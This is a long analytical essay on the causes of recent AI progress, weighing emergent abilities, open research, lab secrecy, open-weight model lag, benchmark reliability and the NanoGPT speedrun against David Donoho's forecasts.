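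*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports a similar pattern in language models and offers a mechanism. An ability appears when the model learns a particular attention pattern, which determines the earlier tokens it draws on. The timing is random, but larger models acquire the ability sooner on average. The researchers could bring out an ability early by altering a few of the components that control attention. They also argue that thousands of small abrupt changes could add up to the smooth fall in loss that scaling laws describe.

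If they are right, a smooth loss curve is poor evidence that individual abilities develop smoothly. But *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

### Predicting a jump

A sudden jump in ability is less mysterious if researchers can forecast it. One way to do this is to test small models more thoroughly. The model in the table that succeeds once in a thousand tries looks incapable on an ordinary test, but a tester who samples thousands of answers will find the successes. A method called PASSUNTIL does this by drawing answers until one passes. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) lists it alongside methods that predict scores from loss or from easier substitute tasks.

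Another approach is fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model a little further on examples of the task. Charlie Snell and colleagues showed in 2024 that fine-tuning can let smaller models use abilities they have but can't otherwise use, according to *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026). A laboratory could look for early signs of an ability in a fine-tuned small model before paying for a large one.

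These methods work only when researchers already have a task to test. Few people would have thought of testing a text predictor on three-digit addition before somebody noticed that large ones could do it, and Wei and colleagues say that the full range of these models' abilities is probably unknown. Predicting scores from loss is also difficult if the score stays at chance until a threshold, because models below the threshold give no indication of where it is. Berti and colleagues add that the link between loss and ability can break down entirely when the test material differs from the training text.

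*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that if a dangerous ability can appear after a small increase in size or training, testing a half-trained model gives limited assurance about the finished one. This holds even if the internal machinery develops gradually, as long as nobody knows how to observe it.

### Reasoning models

Work on reasoning models has made the two sides harder to tell apart. Developers often train these models with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The model tries each problem many times, and the training makes the successful attempts more likely.

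*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) examined problems that models had consistently failed before this training. On the problems they learned to solve, average accuracy rose to about 0.60, which the paper calls a sharp phase transition. Its explanation is still close to Schaeffer's, because it involves multiplying the chances of getting each step right. On a ten-step problem, raising the success rate for each step from 0.70 to 0.95 raises the chance of solving the problem from 0.03 to 0.60. The average covers only problems on which the training worked, so it doesn't show how often the training works.

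In a long calculation, an early mistake usually makes the final answer wrong, even if the marking scheme gives credit for other steps. The chance of finishing correctly is therefore roughly the product of the chances of getting each step right, so it can jump while accuracy at each step improves only moderately.

Changes inside the models can also be gradual. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 internal features that were almost absent before reinforcement learning and rose steadily during it. One becomes active when the model begins to lay out a solution, and another when it introduces a new equation. Several respond to stock phrases such as "we can write", so they may partly reflect a style of writing mathematics rather than an ability to do it.

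*Opening the Black Box* (2026) describes experiments in which small transformers first memorised their training examples and, much later, suddenly began to solve new ones. As with the ten-step problem, the sudden improvement had a gradual cause, because a mechanism that computed answers had been slowly replacing one that memorised them.

### What a jump would explain

Even if every claimed jump were real, curves of ability against size would show only how a model changes as it grows, not why anyone built a model that large. GPT-3 reached the size at which arithmetic appeared because OpenAI paid for the training and Google had published the transformer three years earlier. The curves also can't explain why other laboratories adopted a method, which is half of what Donoho wants to explain.

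Some writers use the word "emergent" more broadly. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, argues that the dispute over scores misses the point, because a network's abilities come from simple units working together and no single unit has them. This may describe neural networks well, but it applies equally to a small network that recognises cats, so it can't explain why progress was faster in some years than in others.

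Jumps in ability are better at explaining why people were surprised. Donoho thinks outsiders missed a decade of steady improvement and then noticed ChatGPT. But according to *Emergence* (2025), ChatGPT also surprised AI researchers, some of whom had thought such abilities were a decade away or impossible. These researchers had access to the earlier results, but if they were watching all-or-nothing scores, they would have seen zeros while the models were improving. Schaeffer's argument can therefore explain their surprise as well as a real jump can.

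Jumps in ability may also help explain the timing of revenue and investment. Lower loss doesn't by itself make a model worth buying. A model that gets each digit right 90 per cent of the time will get most ten-digit sums wrong, and few people would pay for it, while one that gets 99 per cent right may be worth buying. A smooth improvement could therefore lead to a sudden increase in revenue and investment, which pays for more compute and the next set of abilities. This is plausible, but studies of scoring don't test it, and scale would still be the main cause of the progress.

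The emergence explanation also predicts that whoever first trains a big enough model will gain a lead, and that abilities will stop appearing if compute stops growing. The record fits these predictions poorly. On 14 BIG-bench tasks, the largest LaMDA and GPT-3 models performed near chance, but a version of PaLM did better with less training compute and less than half the parameters of either. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data and design changes may explain this.

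Instruction following is an even clearer case. Google researchers at first found that fine-tuning on written instructions helped only models with about 68 billion parameters and made those with 8 billion or fewer worse. Other researchers soon got similar behaviour from a model with 11 billion. OpenAI then produced one with 1.3 billion that human raters preferred to much larger models. Once people know that an ability is possible, they can often get it from a smaller model, though they may still need a large model to discover it first.

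### Donoho's target

In his conclusion, Donoho objects to the popular claim that AI was "achieved" in the past decade, not to Wei's definition. He says the decade's real achievement was the maturing of data science. He also uses the physicists' term "phase transition", but applies it to fields of research that have made it easy to build on other people's computations.

People have often confused the two claims in public. In an article by Stanford HAI, the university's institute for AI, Schaeffer addresses the fear of unpredictable models with emergent powers and says that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". His paper says only that some of the claimed abilities appear to be mirages. Quanta Magazine reported the result along with other scientists' view that it did not fully dispel the idea of emergence.

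The dispute over scores does little to support Donoho's argument. Even if every jump disappeared under a smoother score, large models would still be able to pass exams, and how they became so good would still need explaining.

### Learning from examples in the prompt

The best argument for emergence as a cause of progress concerns a general ability called in-context learning. In few-shot prompting, which GPT-3 made popular in 2020, a user puts a few worked examples into the prompt and adds a new case, and the model continues the pattern. If the examples pair film reviews with the words "positive" or "negative", the model will usually label the next review, although nobody has changed its parameters or trained it for that task. Berti and colleagues note that the media often use "emergent abilities" to mean just in-context learning.

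Before in-context learning, a team that wanted to sort reviews or answer trivia questions typically collected labelled examples and trained a separate model for each task. With it, the team could try a new task by typing a few lines. GPT-3 beat the best specialised models on a collection of trivia questions and on a test of physical common sense. PaLM later did the same on three arithmetic tests, and DeepMind's Flamingo on six tasks that combined pictures and text.

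Wei and colleagues describe the result as a sociological change, in which researchers turned from single-task models to general-purpose ones. This is a much stronger causal claim than a graph of arithmetic scores can support. A new ability changed what thousands of people worked on. It also made their experiments easier to run, much as Donoho says shared code does.

Chain-of-thought prompting, which leads a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer, strengthens the case. In early tests, it beat ordinary prompting only in models trained with about 10²³ FLOP or more, so a university group that tried it on a small model would probably have dropped it. Reasoning models build on the same idea.

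Most of the record-breaking results that drew researchers to general-purpose models came from steady improvement rather than jumps. Wei and colleagues say that these scores followed smooth, predictable curves and so were "not necessarily emergent" by their definition. A general model that improves steadily will still overtake a specialised one at some point, which gives people who build specialised models a good reason to stop. Their behaviour can therefore change abruptly even if the model's ability did not. They also had to know about the results, and they did because OpenAI had published the method and scores and let outsiders query the model, though it did not release the parameters.

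## Progress at laboratories that stopped publishing, 2023 to 2026

In 2020 OpenAI published GPT-3's size, its design and a breakdown of its training data. Its report on GPT-4, in March 2023, gave many test scores but left out the model's size and design, the hardware, the amount of compute, the training data and the training method. OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons. Two months later Google also withheld the size of PaLM 2, though it had described the original PaLM in detail.

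If sharing is the main cause of rapid progress, progress should have slowed once the companies with the best models stopped sharing. This is the most direct test available for language models, but it is imperfect because compute kept growing and many other researchers kept publishing.

### What the companies withhold

A Stanford-led project scores AI companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about how they build their models, the models themselves and how people use them. The average score was 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that it then fell to 40, partly because the 2025 edition added new questions and graded Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. The average was already low in 2023, so most of the secrecy predates the recent decline.

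Rankings within a single year avoid some of these problems, because every company answers the same questions. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, among the six companies graded in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in 2023 but took the last two places in 2025. Anthropic rose from fifth to second. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports, for example, that Meta released its Llama 4 models without a technical report, and that Google released its Gemini 2.5 documents so late that British lawmakers complained.

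Companies across the industry disclose very little about their training data and compute, so outsiders cannot work out how much of a new model's improvement came from better methods.

Donoho made an exception for Meta when he criticised the large laboratories for not sharing. But in April 2026 Meta released its new flagship, Muse Spark, as a closed model, which outsiders can use only through the company's own service. Companies that release their models' parameters also withhold some information. Z.ai, a Chinese company, lets anyone download GLM-5.2 and sell products built on it, but *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* lists the model's training data and some of its methods as undisclosed.

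### Progress after the closing

Epoch AI's capabilities index uses the approach of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, so it can compare models that never took the same tests. It gives each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, a:

Expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. If the slope is 1, a model one unit more capable should score 73 per cent. A program finds the values that best fit all the known scores. Epoch AI then stretches the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150.

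The table shows some of the models that had the highest score when they came out, based on data Epoch AI collected on 1 September 2026.

| Model | Release | Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 |

The best score rose by less than four points in the 15 months after GPT-4, then by more than 32 in the next two years. Epoch AI first estimated that progress sped up in April 2024, from about 8 points a year to 15. The September 2026 analysis instead separates ordinary language models, which improved by 6 points a year up to early 2025, from reasoning models, which began in September 2024 and improved by 14 points a year. By both estimates, the leading companies progressed faster after they had become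 more secretive.

How much they sped up is less certain. The essay *General capability* compares the index to IQ, in which a 15-point gain need not mean the same thing at different levels, so a different scale could make the speed-up look larger or smaller. A measure with a more natural unit also shows a speed-up. The research group METR estimates how long a task can take a skilled person before a model fails at it half the time, and Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that this length began growing 40 per cent faster in October 2024.

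Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of AI capability and judged each curve by how well it predicted results left out of the fit. Progress sped up on three of the measures, all of which focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and developers can train models on the results. Progress on the fourth, WeirdML, showed no change. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setup developers had not trained models for, but its data also cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared.

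The open-research explanation's simplest prediction, that less sharing means slower progress, therefore failed. Sharing may still be useful, because progress might have been even faster if the companies had continued to publish, though nobody can observe that. The explanation also allows for a delay while closed laboratories use earlier public work, but Donoho doesn't say how long it should last. Three and a half years have passed since the GPT-4 report, and each further year of progress at this pace makes the delay less convincing.

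### What closed laboratories still take from the open field

Someone who credits open research for the progress can argue that these laboratories continued to rely on it. Their use of open software is the easiest part to confirm. OpenAI announced in 2020 that it would standardise on PyTorch, a free machine-learning library that Facebook developed.

Hiring is another easily observed link to open research. A company that hires people trained on it gets their knowledge without having to publish anything in return. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, who built AlexNet, joined Google in 2013, and Sutskever later co-founded OpenAI. But such hiring also fits the scale explanation, since the companies that could afford the most compute could also afford the highest salaries.

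The transformer and chain-of-thought prompting both came from published papers. But these laboratories no longer disclose what goes into their models, so outsiders can't tell how many newer public methods they use, or how many they had already discovered on their own.

Closed laboratories have mostly kept competing on public benchmarks, although Donoho worried that they might stop and benefit from uncritical discussion. The capabilities index would not exist without the scores they publish. They are less open about how they ran the tests.

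Part of the defence is that Donoho's three practices could continue inside a company that doesn't publish. A company with hundreds of researchers can give them all the same code, data and internal leaderboard. An employee could then rerun a colleague's experiment in minutes, with fewer legal and technical obstacles than an outsider would face.

This is plausible, but outsiders can't check it. Even people a company lets in can share only part of what they see. According to the website Globaia, METR estimated in November 2026 that progress at Anthropic had about doubled, and admitted that the public had to rely on METR's judgement far more than was ideal.

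The two halves of the defence lead to different predictions, so a defender who switches between them can explain any result. If closed laboratories depend on public work, they should slow down when enough others stop publishing. If sharing inside one company is enough, they need never slow down, and the case for publishing becomes much weaker. Donoho's account favours the first prediction, because he thinks the exchange gets its power from thousands of people around the world.

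### How o1's secret became public

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first widely used reasoning model, which it had trained with reinforcement learning. On the AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school pupils, o1 solved 74 per cent of the problems at the first attempt, compared with 12 per cent for the earlier GPT-4o. OpenAI said that accuracy rose with more training and with more time spent on each answer. It did not publish the training method, and it hid the model's full reasoning from users, giving competitive advantage as one of its reasons.

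The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 four months later, in January 2025. R1 scores 139.7 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 135.8 for the preview of o1 and 142.7 for the full version, which had come out a few weeks before R1.

DeepSeek disclosed much more than OpenAI had. It let anyone download, change and resell the model, and published a paper explaining the main steps of its training. In one experiment, the company gave its existing language model, V3, mathematics and programming problems whose answers a program could check. It rewarded correct answers and showed the model no human examples of reasoning. The share of AIME problems the model solved at the first attempt rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent. The paper also described two approaches that had not worked, which could save other groups from trying them.

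But DeepSeek did not release R1's training data or training code. R1 therefore failed Donoho's test for shared code, because outsiders could run the finished model but not reproduce its training.

### GRPO and the rebuilds

The training method is called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The model tries each problem several times, and the method compares each attempt with the rest of the group:

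Advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two are correct. Each correct answer scores 1 and each wrong one 0, so the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. A correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and a wrong one has −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the correct attempts more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely. If all eight attempts are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

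An older method, PPO, usually trains a second network to estimate how well the model is likely to do. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves a lot of memory. DeepSeek's method thus simplified one that OpenAI had published in 2017, when it still shared most of its research.

DeepSeek described GRPO in February 2024, seven months before o1. *The benefits of open-source AI* (Blankvoort, 2026) tracked how often the term appeared in new papers and found that researchers took it up extremely quickly after DeepSeek's success. The count is a rough measure of use because it includes papers that only mention or criticise GRPO, but it suggests that publishing the method was not enough to make it popular. Researchers adopted it in large numbers once a model trained with it had succeeded, much as they adopted convolutional networks after AlexNet won.

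The first reproductions of DeepSeek's method took days. Researchers at Berkeley used the same kind of reinforcement learning to train a small model to solve a number puzzle for under $30. Matching DeepSeek's results took longer. A team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University applied plain GRPO to a model with 32 billion parameters, which scored 30 per cent on the AIME, while DeepSeek had reported 47 per cent for a model of that size. In March 2025, after making several changes, the team reached 50 per cent and released its code and data. Other groups had been able to start from DeepSeek's paper, but the details it omitted delayed them by about two months.

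Companies built on DeepSeek's model as well as its method. Hugging Face's *One Year Since the "DeepSeek Moment"* (2026) reports that Baidu went from releasing no models on Hugging Face's platform in 2024 to releasing more than 100 in 2025. In November 2025 the American start-up Deep Cogito published what Hugging Face calls the leading open-weight model from the United States, a fine-tuned version of DeepSeek-V3.

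The history of reasoning models supports Donoho's view that ideas spread quickly and are hard to keep secret. It gives less support to his view of where ideas come from. Chain-of-thought prompting and reinforcement learning were both public, and anyone with enough compute could have combined them, but a closed company was the first to show how well the combination worked.

### How far behind open-weight models are

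R1's four-month lag was typical. Epoch AI measures the lag for each day in a period by taking the best open-weight model available and counting the days since the last date on which no released model was clearly better. The lag averaged four months from January to May 2026, compared with three months in an earlier analysis covering January 2023 to October 2025.

The test is generous, because it counts an open-weight model as having caught up if it might plausibly be as good, given the uncertainty in the scores. If the model has to score higher, the average lag for 2026 becomes six months. That figure fits the other evidence better, since the average gap was 8 points and the best closed models, which improve by 14 points a year, take nearly seven months to gain that much.

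Other tests show similar or longer lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists results for hacking and for a visual reasoning test that uses photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) estimated the lag on its own hacking tasks. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports another estimate, from Lyptus Research.

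| Test | Published | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General index, generous test | May 2026 | 4 months |
| General index, strict test | May 2026 | 6 months |
| Hacking, Lyptus Research | 2026 | 5.7 months |
| Hacking, UK AISI | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Furniture assembly, Epoch AI | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Hacking, Epoch AI | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

UK AISI's estimate had previously been 6 to 10 months, so on its tasks the gap was closing.

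The September data also give a newer estimate of the lag in general ability. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, scored 157.3. A closed model had first passed that level on 5 March, so K3 was a little over four months behind at release. By 1 September no open-weight model in the data had beaten K3, and the lag had grown to almost six months. But the gap in score had shrunk to about five points, because the closed companies had not set a new record since June.

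The true lag may be longer than any of these figures. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public tests. For example, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, announced in August 2026, scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a public test of finding known security flaws, and beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But on Epoch AI's broader hacking index, it was 6 to 7 months behind. The American government's testing centre, CAISI, had likewise judged the previous version, GLM-5.2, significantly less capable at hacking than the best closed models.

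Closed companies also hold back some of their strongest models, which then don't appear in the comparison at all.

### Learning from a rival's answers

A short lag is weaker evidence than it seems that a community can match secret work by sharing its own, because a developer can also catch up by training a model on the answers of a better one, a technique called distillation. The developer collects thousands of questions, pays for a closed model's answers to them, and trains its own model to give similar answers. The new model can gain abilities that the developer would not have known how to produce.

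If open-weight developers do this on a large scale, the lag mainly measures how quickly they can copy a model once it is on sale. It doesn't show how long they would need without access to the model, which could be years, or how long a company could keep its lead if it stopped selling access. A closed laboratory that hides its methods still gives away part of what it knows when it sells its model's answers.

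In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. DeepSeek later denied doing so deliberately, but said the web pages in its training data included many answers written by OpenAI's models. R1's reasoning is harder to explain by distillation, because OpenAI had hidden o1's full chains of thought. DeepSeek's experiment without human examples also shows that reinforcement learning can produce much of the improvement.

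Skill is another explanation for the short lag. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, a commentary on Z.ai's model, says the simplest reason for the company's success is that it is very good at its work. Z.ai's GLM models began at Tsinghua University in 2021, well before ChatGPT. Skill and distillation could both have contributed, and only the training data would show how much each did.

The missing data also limits what other researchers can learn from open-weight models, as Recht argues. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Rulin Shao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a mathematical model from Alibaba's Qwen family, and its score on a standard test rose by about 29 points. When they assigned the rewards at random, the score still rose by about 21 points. Random rewards did not work on Meta's Llama models or on OLMo, whose training data is public. Many groups had been using Qwen models to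 compare training methods. Some of the gains they reported may have come from abilities or test questions that the models had already learned, but the groups could not check this without Alibaba's training data.

Open-weight companies are therefore an imperfect substitute for Donoho's open community. They release models that others can modify, and they often describe their methods well. But they compete for customers, keep their data private and may depend on the closed models they are trying to match.

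### Benchmarks as referees

The evidence for both the speed-up and the lag relies on benchmark scores, and several important benchmarks have proved unreliable. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real problems from public Python projects. A model has to change the code to solve each problem, and automatic tests check whether the change works. For about a year and a half, companies used this benchmark as one of their main measures of programming ability.

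In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that models often failed. At least 59.4 per cent of them, or about 82 problems, had faulty tests that could reject a correct solution. Those 82 make up 16 per cent of the whole benchmark. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems during training. It stopped using the benchmark and for the time being recommended SWE-bench Pro, which keeps some of its problems private.

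Faulty tests hide progress among the best models, while test problems that leak into training data exaggerate it. ImageNet's test set remained useful through years of reuse partly because researchers did not train on it, but a company that trains on much of the web may train on test problems by accident. Outsiders can't easily check whether this has happened, because the leading companies keep their training data secret. This secrecy may have harmed benchmarks more than it slowed the companies' progress.

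Chatbot Arena ranks models by the votes of users, who ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models and pick the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that a few companies could test many versions privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. The highest-rated of 27 equally good versions will, by luck, score about two standard deviations above their average. If each rating has a standard deviation of 10 points, that is a 20-point advantage, although new votes on the published version should gradually remove it.

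The companies also received unequal amounts of data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI each got about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models received less than a third between them. More data on what users ask and prefer makes it easier to tune a model to the contest. The leaderboard therefore helped the companies that were already ahead more than it helped outsiders, whereas Donoho expects a public leaderboard to help outsiders catch up.

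Benchmarks also become too easy sooner than they used to. Lotfi and colleagues cite a study of 60 language-model benchmarks, most of which could no longer separate the best models. Developers then replace them with harder ones, so comparisons over several years depend on statistical links between tests, as in Epoch AI's index. These problems make the exact size of the speed-up uncertain, but they are much less likely to have hidden a serious slowdown, since METR's measure and tests of several kinds all show large improvements.

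### Donoho's forecasts three years later

In October 2023, Donoho thought that "brutal scaling" was unlikely to pay off over the next decade as it had over the last. That forecast runs to 2033, and the evidence so far is mixed. Performance has risen faster than before, but the models trained with the most compute have not always scored highest. Epoch AI roughly estimates that xAI used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, about eight times its estimate for GPT-5, which came out a month later and scored slightly higher. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026, scored about the same as Grok 4 with less than an eightieth of the compute.

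These comparisons support Donoho's view that better methods can replace a great deal of brute force. However, the estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are speculative, and Kimi K2.5 may have benefited from the answers of closed models that cost far more to train. Training figures also leave out the large amount of compute that reasoning models use each time they answer a question.

His claim that training costs could not rise another hundredfold has not failed yet. If the estimates are right, Grok 4 used about 24 times as much compute as GPT-4 and, at the rate Barnett estimates computation gets cheaper, cost perhaps 13 times as much to train. A model that cost more than a hundred times as much to train as GPT-4 would immediately refute the forecast, but the forecast can't be confirmed before 2033.

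Donoho also called the closed companies' escape from open competition "likely temporary". He quoted a leaked memo in which a Google employee wrote that the company had "no moat", or lasting protection from rivals. He was right that others would soon match each achievement. But each time, closed companies have produced a new one, and in 2026 their lead was about the same as before or slightly larger. Donoho did not say when the lead should end.

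| Forecast from 2023 | Result by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| Brute scaling is unlikely to pay off as it did before | Undecided until 2033 |
| Training costs can't rise another hundredfold | Not refuted; undecided until 2033 |
| Others will soon match each laboratory's achievements | Correct so far, usually within four to seven months |
| The closed laboratories' lead is temporary | Not yet true; no deadline |
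| The move to open research is irreversible | Wrong for the leading companies |

Donoho's last forecast has proved the least accurate. He argued that researchers would always want to share and that the technology for sharing was here to stay. Both are still true, and many academics do share their work, but he underestimated companies' reasons not to. A company that gives away a method could lose billions of dollars. He also predicted that fields with restrictions on sharing would fall noticeably behind, but the companies that restrict it most have not.

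The laboratories that stopped publishing may have avoided a slowdown because others kept publishing, the most useful now being the Chinese companies that release open-weight models. If these companies also stopped sharing their work, the open-research explanation would face a much harder test. A small sign of this came in August 2026, when Z.ai at first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners.

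## Training-speed contests and AI agents that run the experiments

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a set loss in the least time. Anyone may edit the public training program, and everyone uses the same data and the same hardware, eight GPUs, so nobody can win by buying more computers. The contest is therefore better evidence of what open research achieves by itself than the record of the companies that build the largest language models, because those companies differ in money and talent as well as in what they publish.

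### Eighty-two records

The researcher Keller Jordan set up the contest in 2024. The model has about 124 million parameters, like the smallest version of GPT-2, and learns from FineWeb, a public collection of web text. It must reach a loss of 3.28 on text held out from training, which means it typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 3.8 per cent. The starting program, OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy's reconstruction of GPT-2, took 45 minutes on eight H100s.

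METR (2026) counted 82 records and a 33-fold speed-up by April 2026. In June the start-up Recursive reported a time of 77.5 seconds. The table shows the five records that cut the time by the largest percentage.

| Record | Date | Main changes | Minutes before | Minutes after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | June 2024 | Better learning rate, rotary position encoding | 45 | 31.4 |
| 3 | October 2024 | Muon, a new way of updating the parameters | 31.4 | 24.9 |
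| 5 | October 2024 | Several changes to the network and its starting values | 22.3 | 15.2 |
| 9 | November 2024 | Extra connections between layers, smaller adjustments | 10.8 | 8.2 |
| 12 | November 2024 | FlexAttention, new software for attention over long texts | 7.2 | 5.0 |

Together these five made training about five times faster. The other 76 improvements combined sped it up by a further factor of more than six, although none after the 19th record cut the time by more than 8 per cent. This is good evidence for Donoho's view that many small, shared improvements can add up to rapid progress.

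The *Modded-NanoGPT* contest (Jordan, 2024) combines shared data, shared code and a public benchmark. Jordan lists a few commands that download the data and rerun the current record, and entrants publish their code and logs. He also promises to publicise new records, and quotes Recht's remark that AI advances by "inventing games and gloating to goad others to play".

METR found that ten of the 38 contributors produced 90 per cent of the speed-up, and estimated that the whole effort took about 1,650 hours, worth perhaps $250,000. Two of the most active contributors had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on GPU time, and one said that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute". A contest that fixes the size of the model is bound to make compute look less important, but the low cost shows that the improvements did not need a large laboratory.

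Many of the ideas came from outside the contest. METR (2026) analyzed the first 77 records and attributed a 6.7-fold speed-up to techniques that entrants imported from papers or software libraries, a threefold speed-up to techniques they adapted, and a 1.6-fold speed-up to their own inventions. The speedrun was therefore very good at combining public research, but it probably couldn't have replaced it.

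### One record and its successors

The 14th record shows how quickly entrants built on one another's work. On 4 December 2024, Braden Koszarsky gave each token an extra list of learned numbers to mix into the information that attention passes on. A recent paper inspired the idea, which cut the training time from 4.66 to 4.41 minutes.

Because the loss varies by chance from run to run, an entrant has to show that the average is really below the target. With n runs, an average loss of m and a standard deviation of s, the usual test calculates:

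z = (3.28 − m) × √n / s

Jordan's rules require less than a 1 per cent chance that a program which misses the target would do this well by luck, which corresponds to a z of about 2.33. If an entrant's runs average 3.279 with a standard deviation of 0.0013, four runs give a z of only 1.54, and the entrant would need ten runs to meet the rule.

Four days after Koszarsky's record, two other entrants rearranged his extra numbers and improved the code, cutting the time to 3.95 minutes. One of them, You Jiacheng, reached 3.80 minutes two days later and 3.57 a week after that, with further changes to the same idea and to other parts of the program. Koszarsky's record had cut the time by 5 per cent, and the next three cut it by another 19 per cent within two weeks. Speech researchers in the 1990s could not have moved so fast, because they had to rebuild a rival's system from a description.

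### Why the gains look larger than in Gundlach's experiments

Gundlach and colleagues found that the newer components they tested, including the transformer, together reduced the compute needed at small scale by less than a factor of ten. Training in the speedrun became 33 times faster, even though the speedrun began with a transformer.

The program got faster mostly by doing less arithmetic. By early 2025, it needed 0.73 billion tokens of text instead of 10 billion. A program can also finish sooner by keeping the chips busier or using less precise numbers. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Hans Gundlach estimated how many operations each record needed and found that speedups of this kind explained only a factor of 1.1 over the whole contest.

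The figure of 1.1 probably understates how much engineering sped up training. Three of the first ten records upgraded the software, divided Muon's work among the GPUs or stored intermediate results less precisely, and together they made training about 1.3 times faster. For one period in 2025, *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* attributes roughly 9 of the 28 seconds saved to engineering. Other changes may have hidden some of these gains by making the chips less efficient. Gundlach also relied on AI models for his estimates. But even if engineering had made training 1.5 times faster, a 22-fold gain would remain.

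The age of the starting program explains more. The program followed a recipe close to OpenAI's from 2019, so the early entrants were mostly catching up with published work. Gundlach therefore spreads the gain over the seven years to 2026, which gives about 1.6-fold a year. That is close to what his team's paper implies for models trained with about 10¹⁸ FLOP. The match is worse for 2019 to 2023, the period that both cover. The speedrun's rate implies a 6.8-fold gain, while the team's experiments predict 2.9-fold.

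Tuning to a single target may account for part of this difference. Entrants can choose settings that suit exactly this model size and a loss of 3.28, and Jordan says some of the methods are unlikely to work at larger scale. He tested this in October 2024 by training a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Matching GPT-2's score on a test of common sense cost $233 with the speedrun's methods, compared with $576 with Karpathy's program. The cost fell by a factor of 2.5, at a time when training the small model had become 3.75 times faster, so most of the gain remained in a model twelve times larger.

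Gundlach also thinks his team probably missed some innovations. They tested a short list of well-known components, whereas speedrun entrants could try anything. The contest suggests that small changes add up to more than his first experiments indicated. It doesn't refute his main claim, though, since none of its methods clearly becomes more valuable with scale as the transformer did.

### From the speedrun to large models

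The best evidence that the contest influenced work outside it is that the developers of the large open-weight models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 adopted the optimiser Muon. An optimiser is the part of a training program that determines how to change the parameters after each batch of examples.

AdamW, the usual choice, adjusts each parameter separately. Muon treats most of a layer's parameters as a matrix. The change that training suggests for this matrix is usually strong in a few directions and weak in the rest, and Muon makes the strengths nearly equal, so the model also learns from the weak ones. It first scales the matrix so that no direction has a strength above 1. Then it applies a formula five times, which turns each strength, s, into:

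3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵

A strength of 1 ends up at about 0.70 and a strength of 0.1 at about 0.71, so a tenfold difference almost disappears. Muon can do this to the whole matrix with a few multiplications, which GPUs perform quickly. Jordan says calculating the directions exactly would have been too slow to be useful.

He had worked out many of the details in an earlier race to train models on CIFAR-10, and Jeremy Bernstein, another researcher, had sent him a draft paper suggesting the procedure. Muon went from a draft and two public contests to use in models thousands of times larger, much as Donoho would predict. Its success also shows that a contest between small models can find a method that works in large ones, though we can't tell from one success how many such methods a contest like this misses.

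The speedrun has also made small models much cheaper to train. Karpathy, quoted by Willison (2026), said in January 2026 that his own training program could produce a model that beat GPT-2 for about $73, whereas training GPT-2 cost roughly $43,000 in 2019. He said that many of the program's latest improvements had come from the speedrun. Cheaper computing also accounts for a large part of the saving.

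### Computing on research artifacts

Donoho expected programs to take over much of the work that speedrun entrants do. He calls this computing on research artifacts. Once researchers put their data, code and scores online, a program can change a published workflow, run it again and keep the new version if it scores better.

Donoho describes two simple ways to do this. A wrapper adds a step before or after the existing workflow, such as cleaning the data first. A tweak varies settings the original researchers had not explored and keeps the best combination. He says much recent machine-learning research consists of these two operations, and that software has already automated some of this work.

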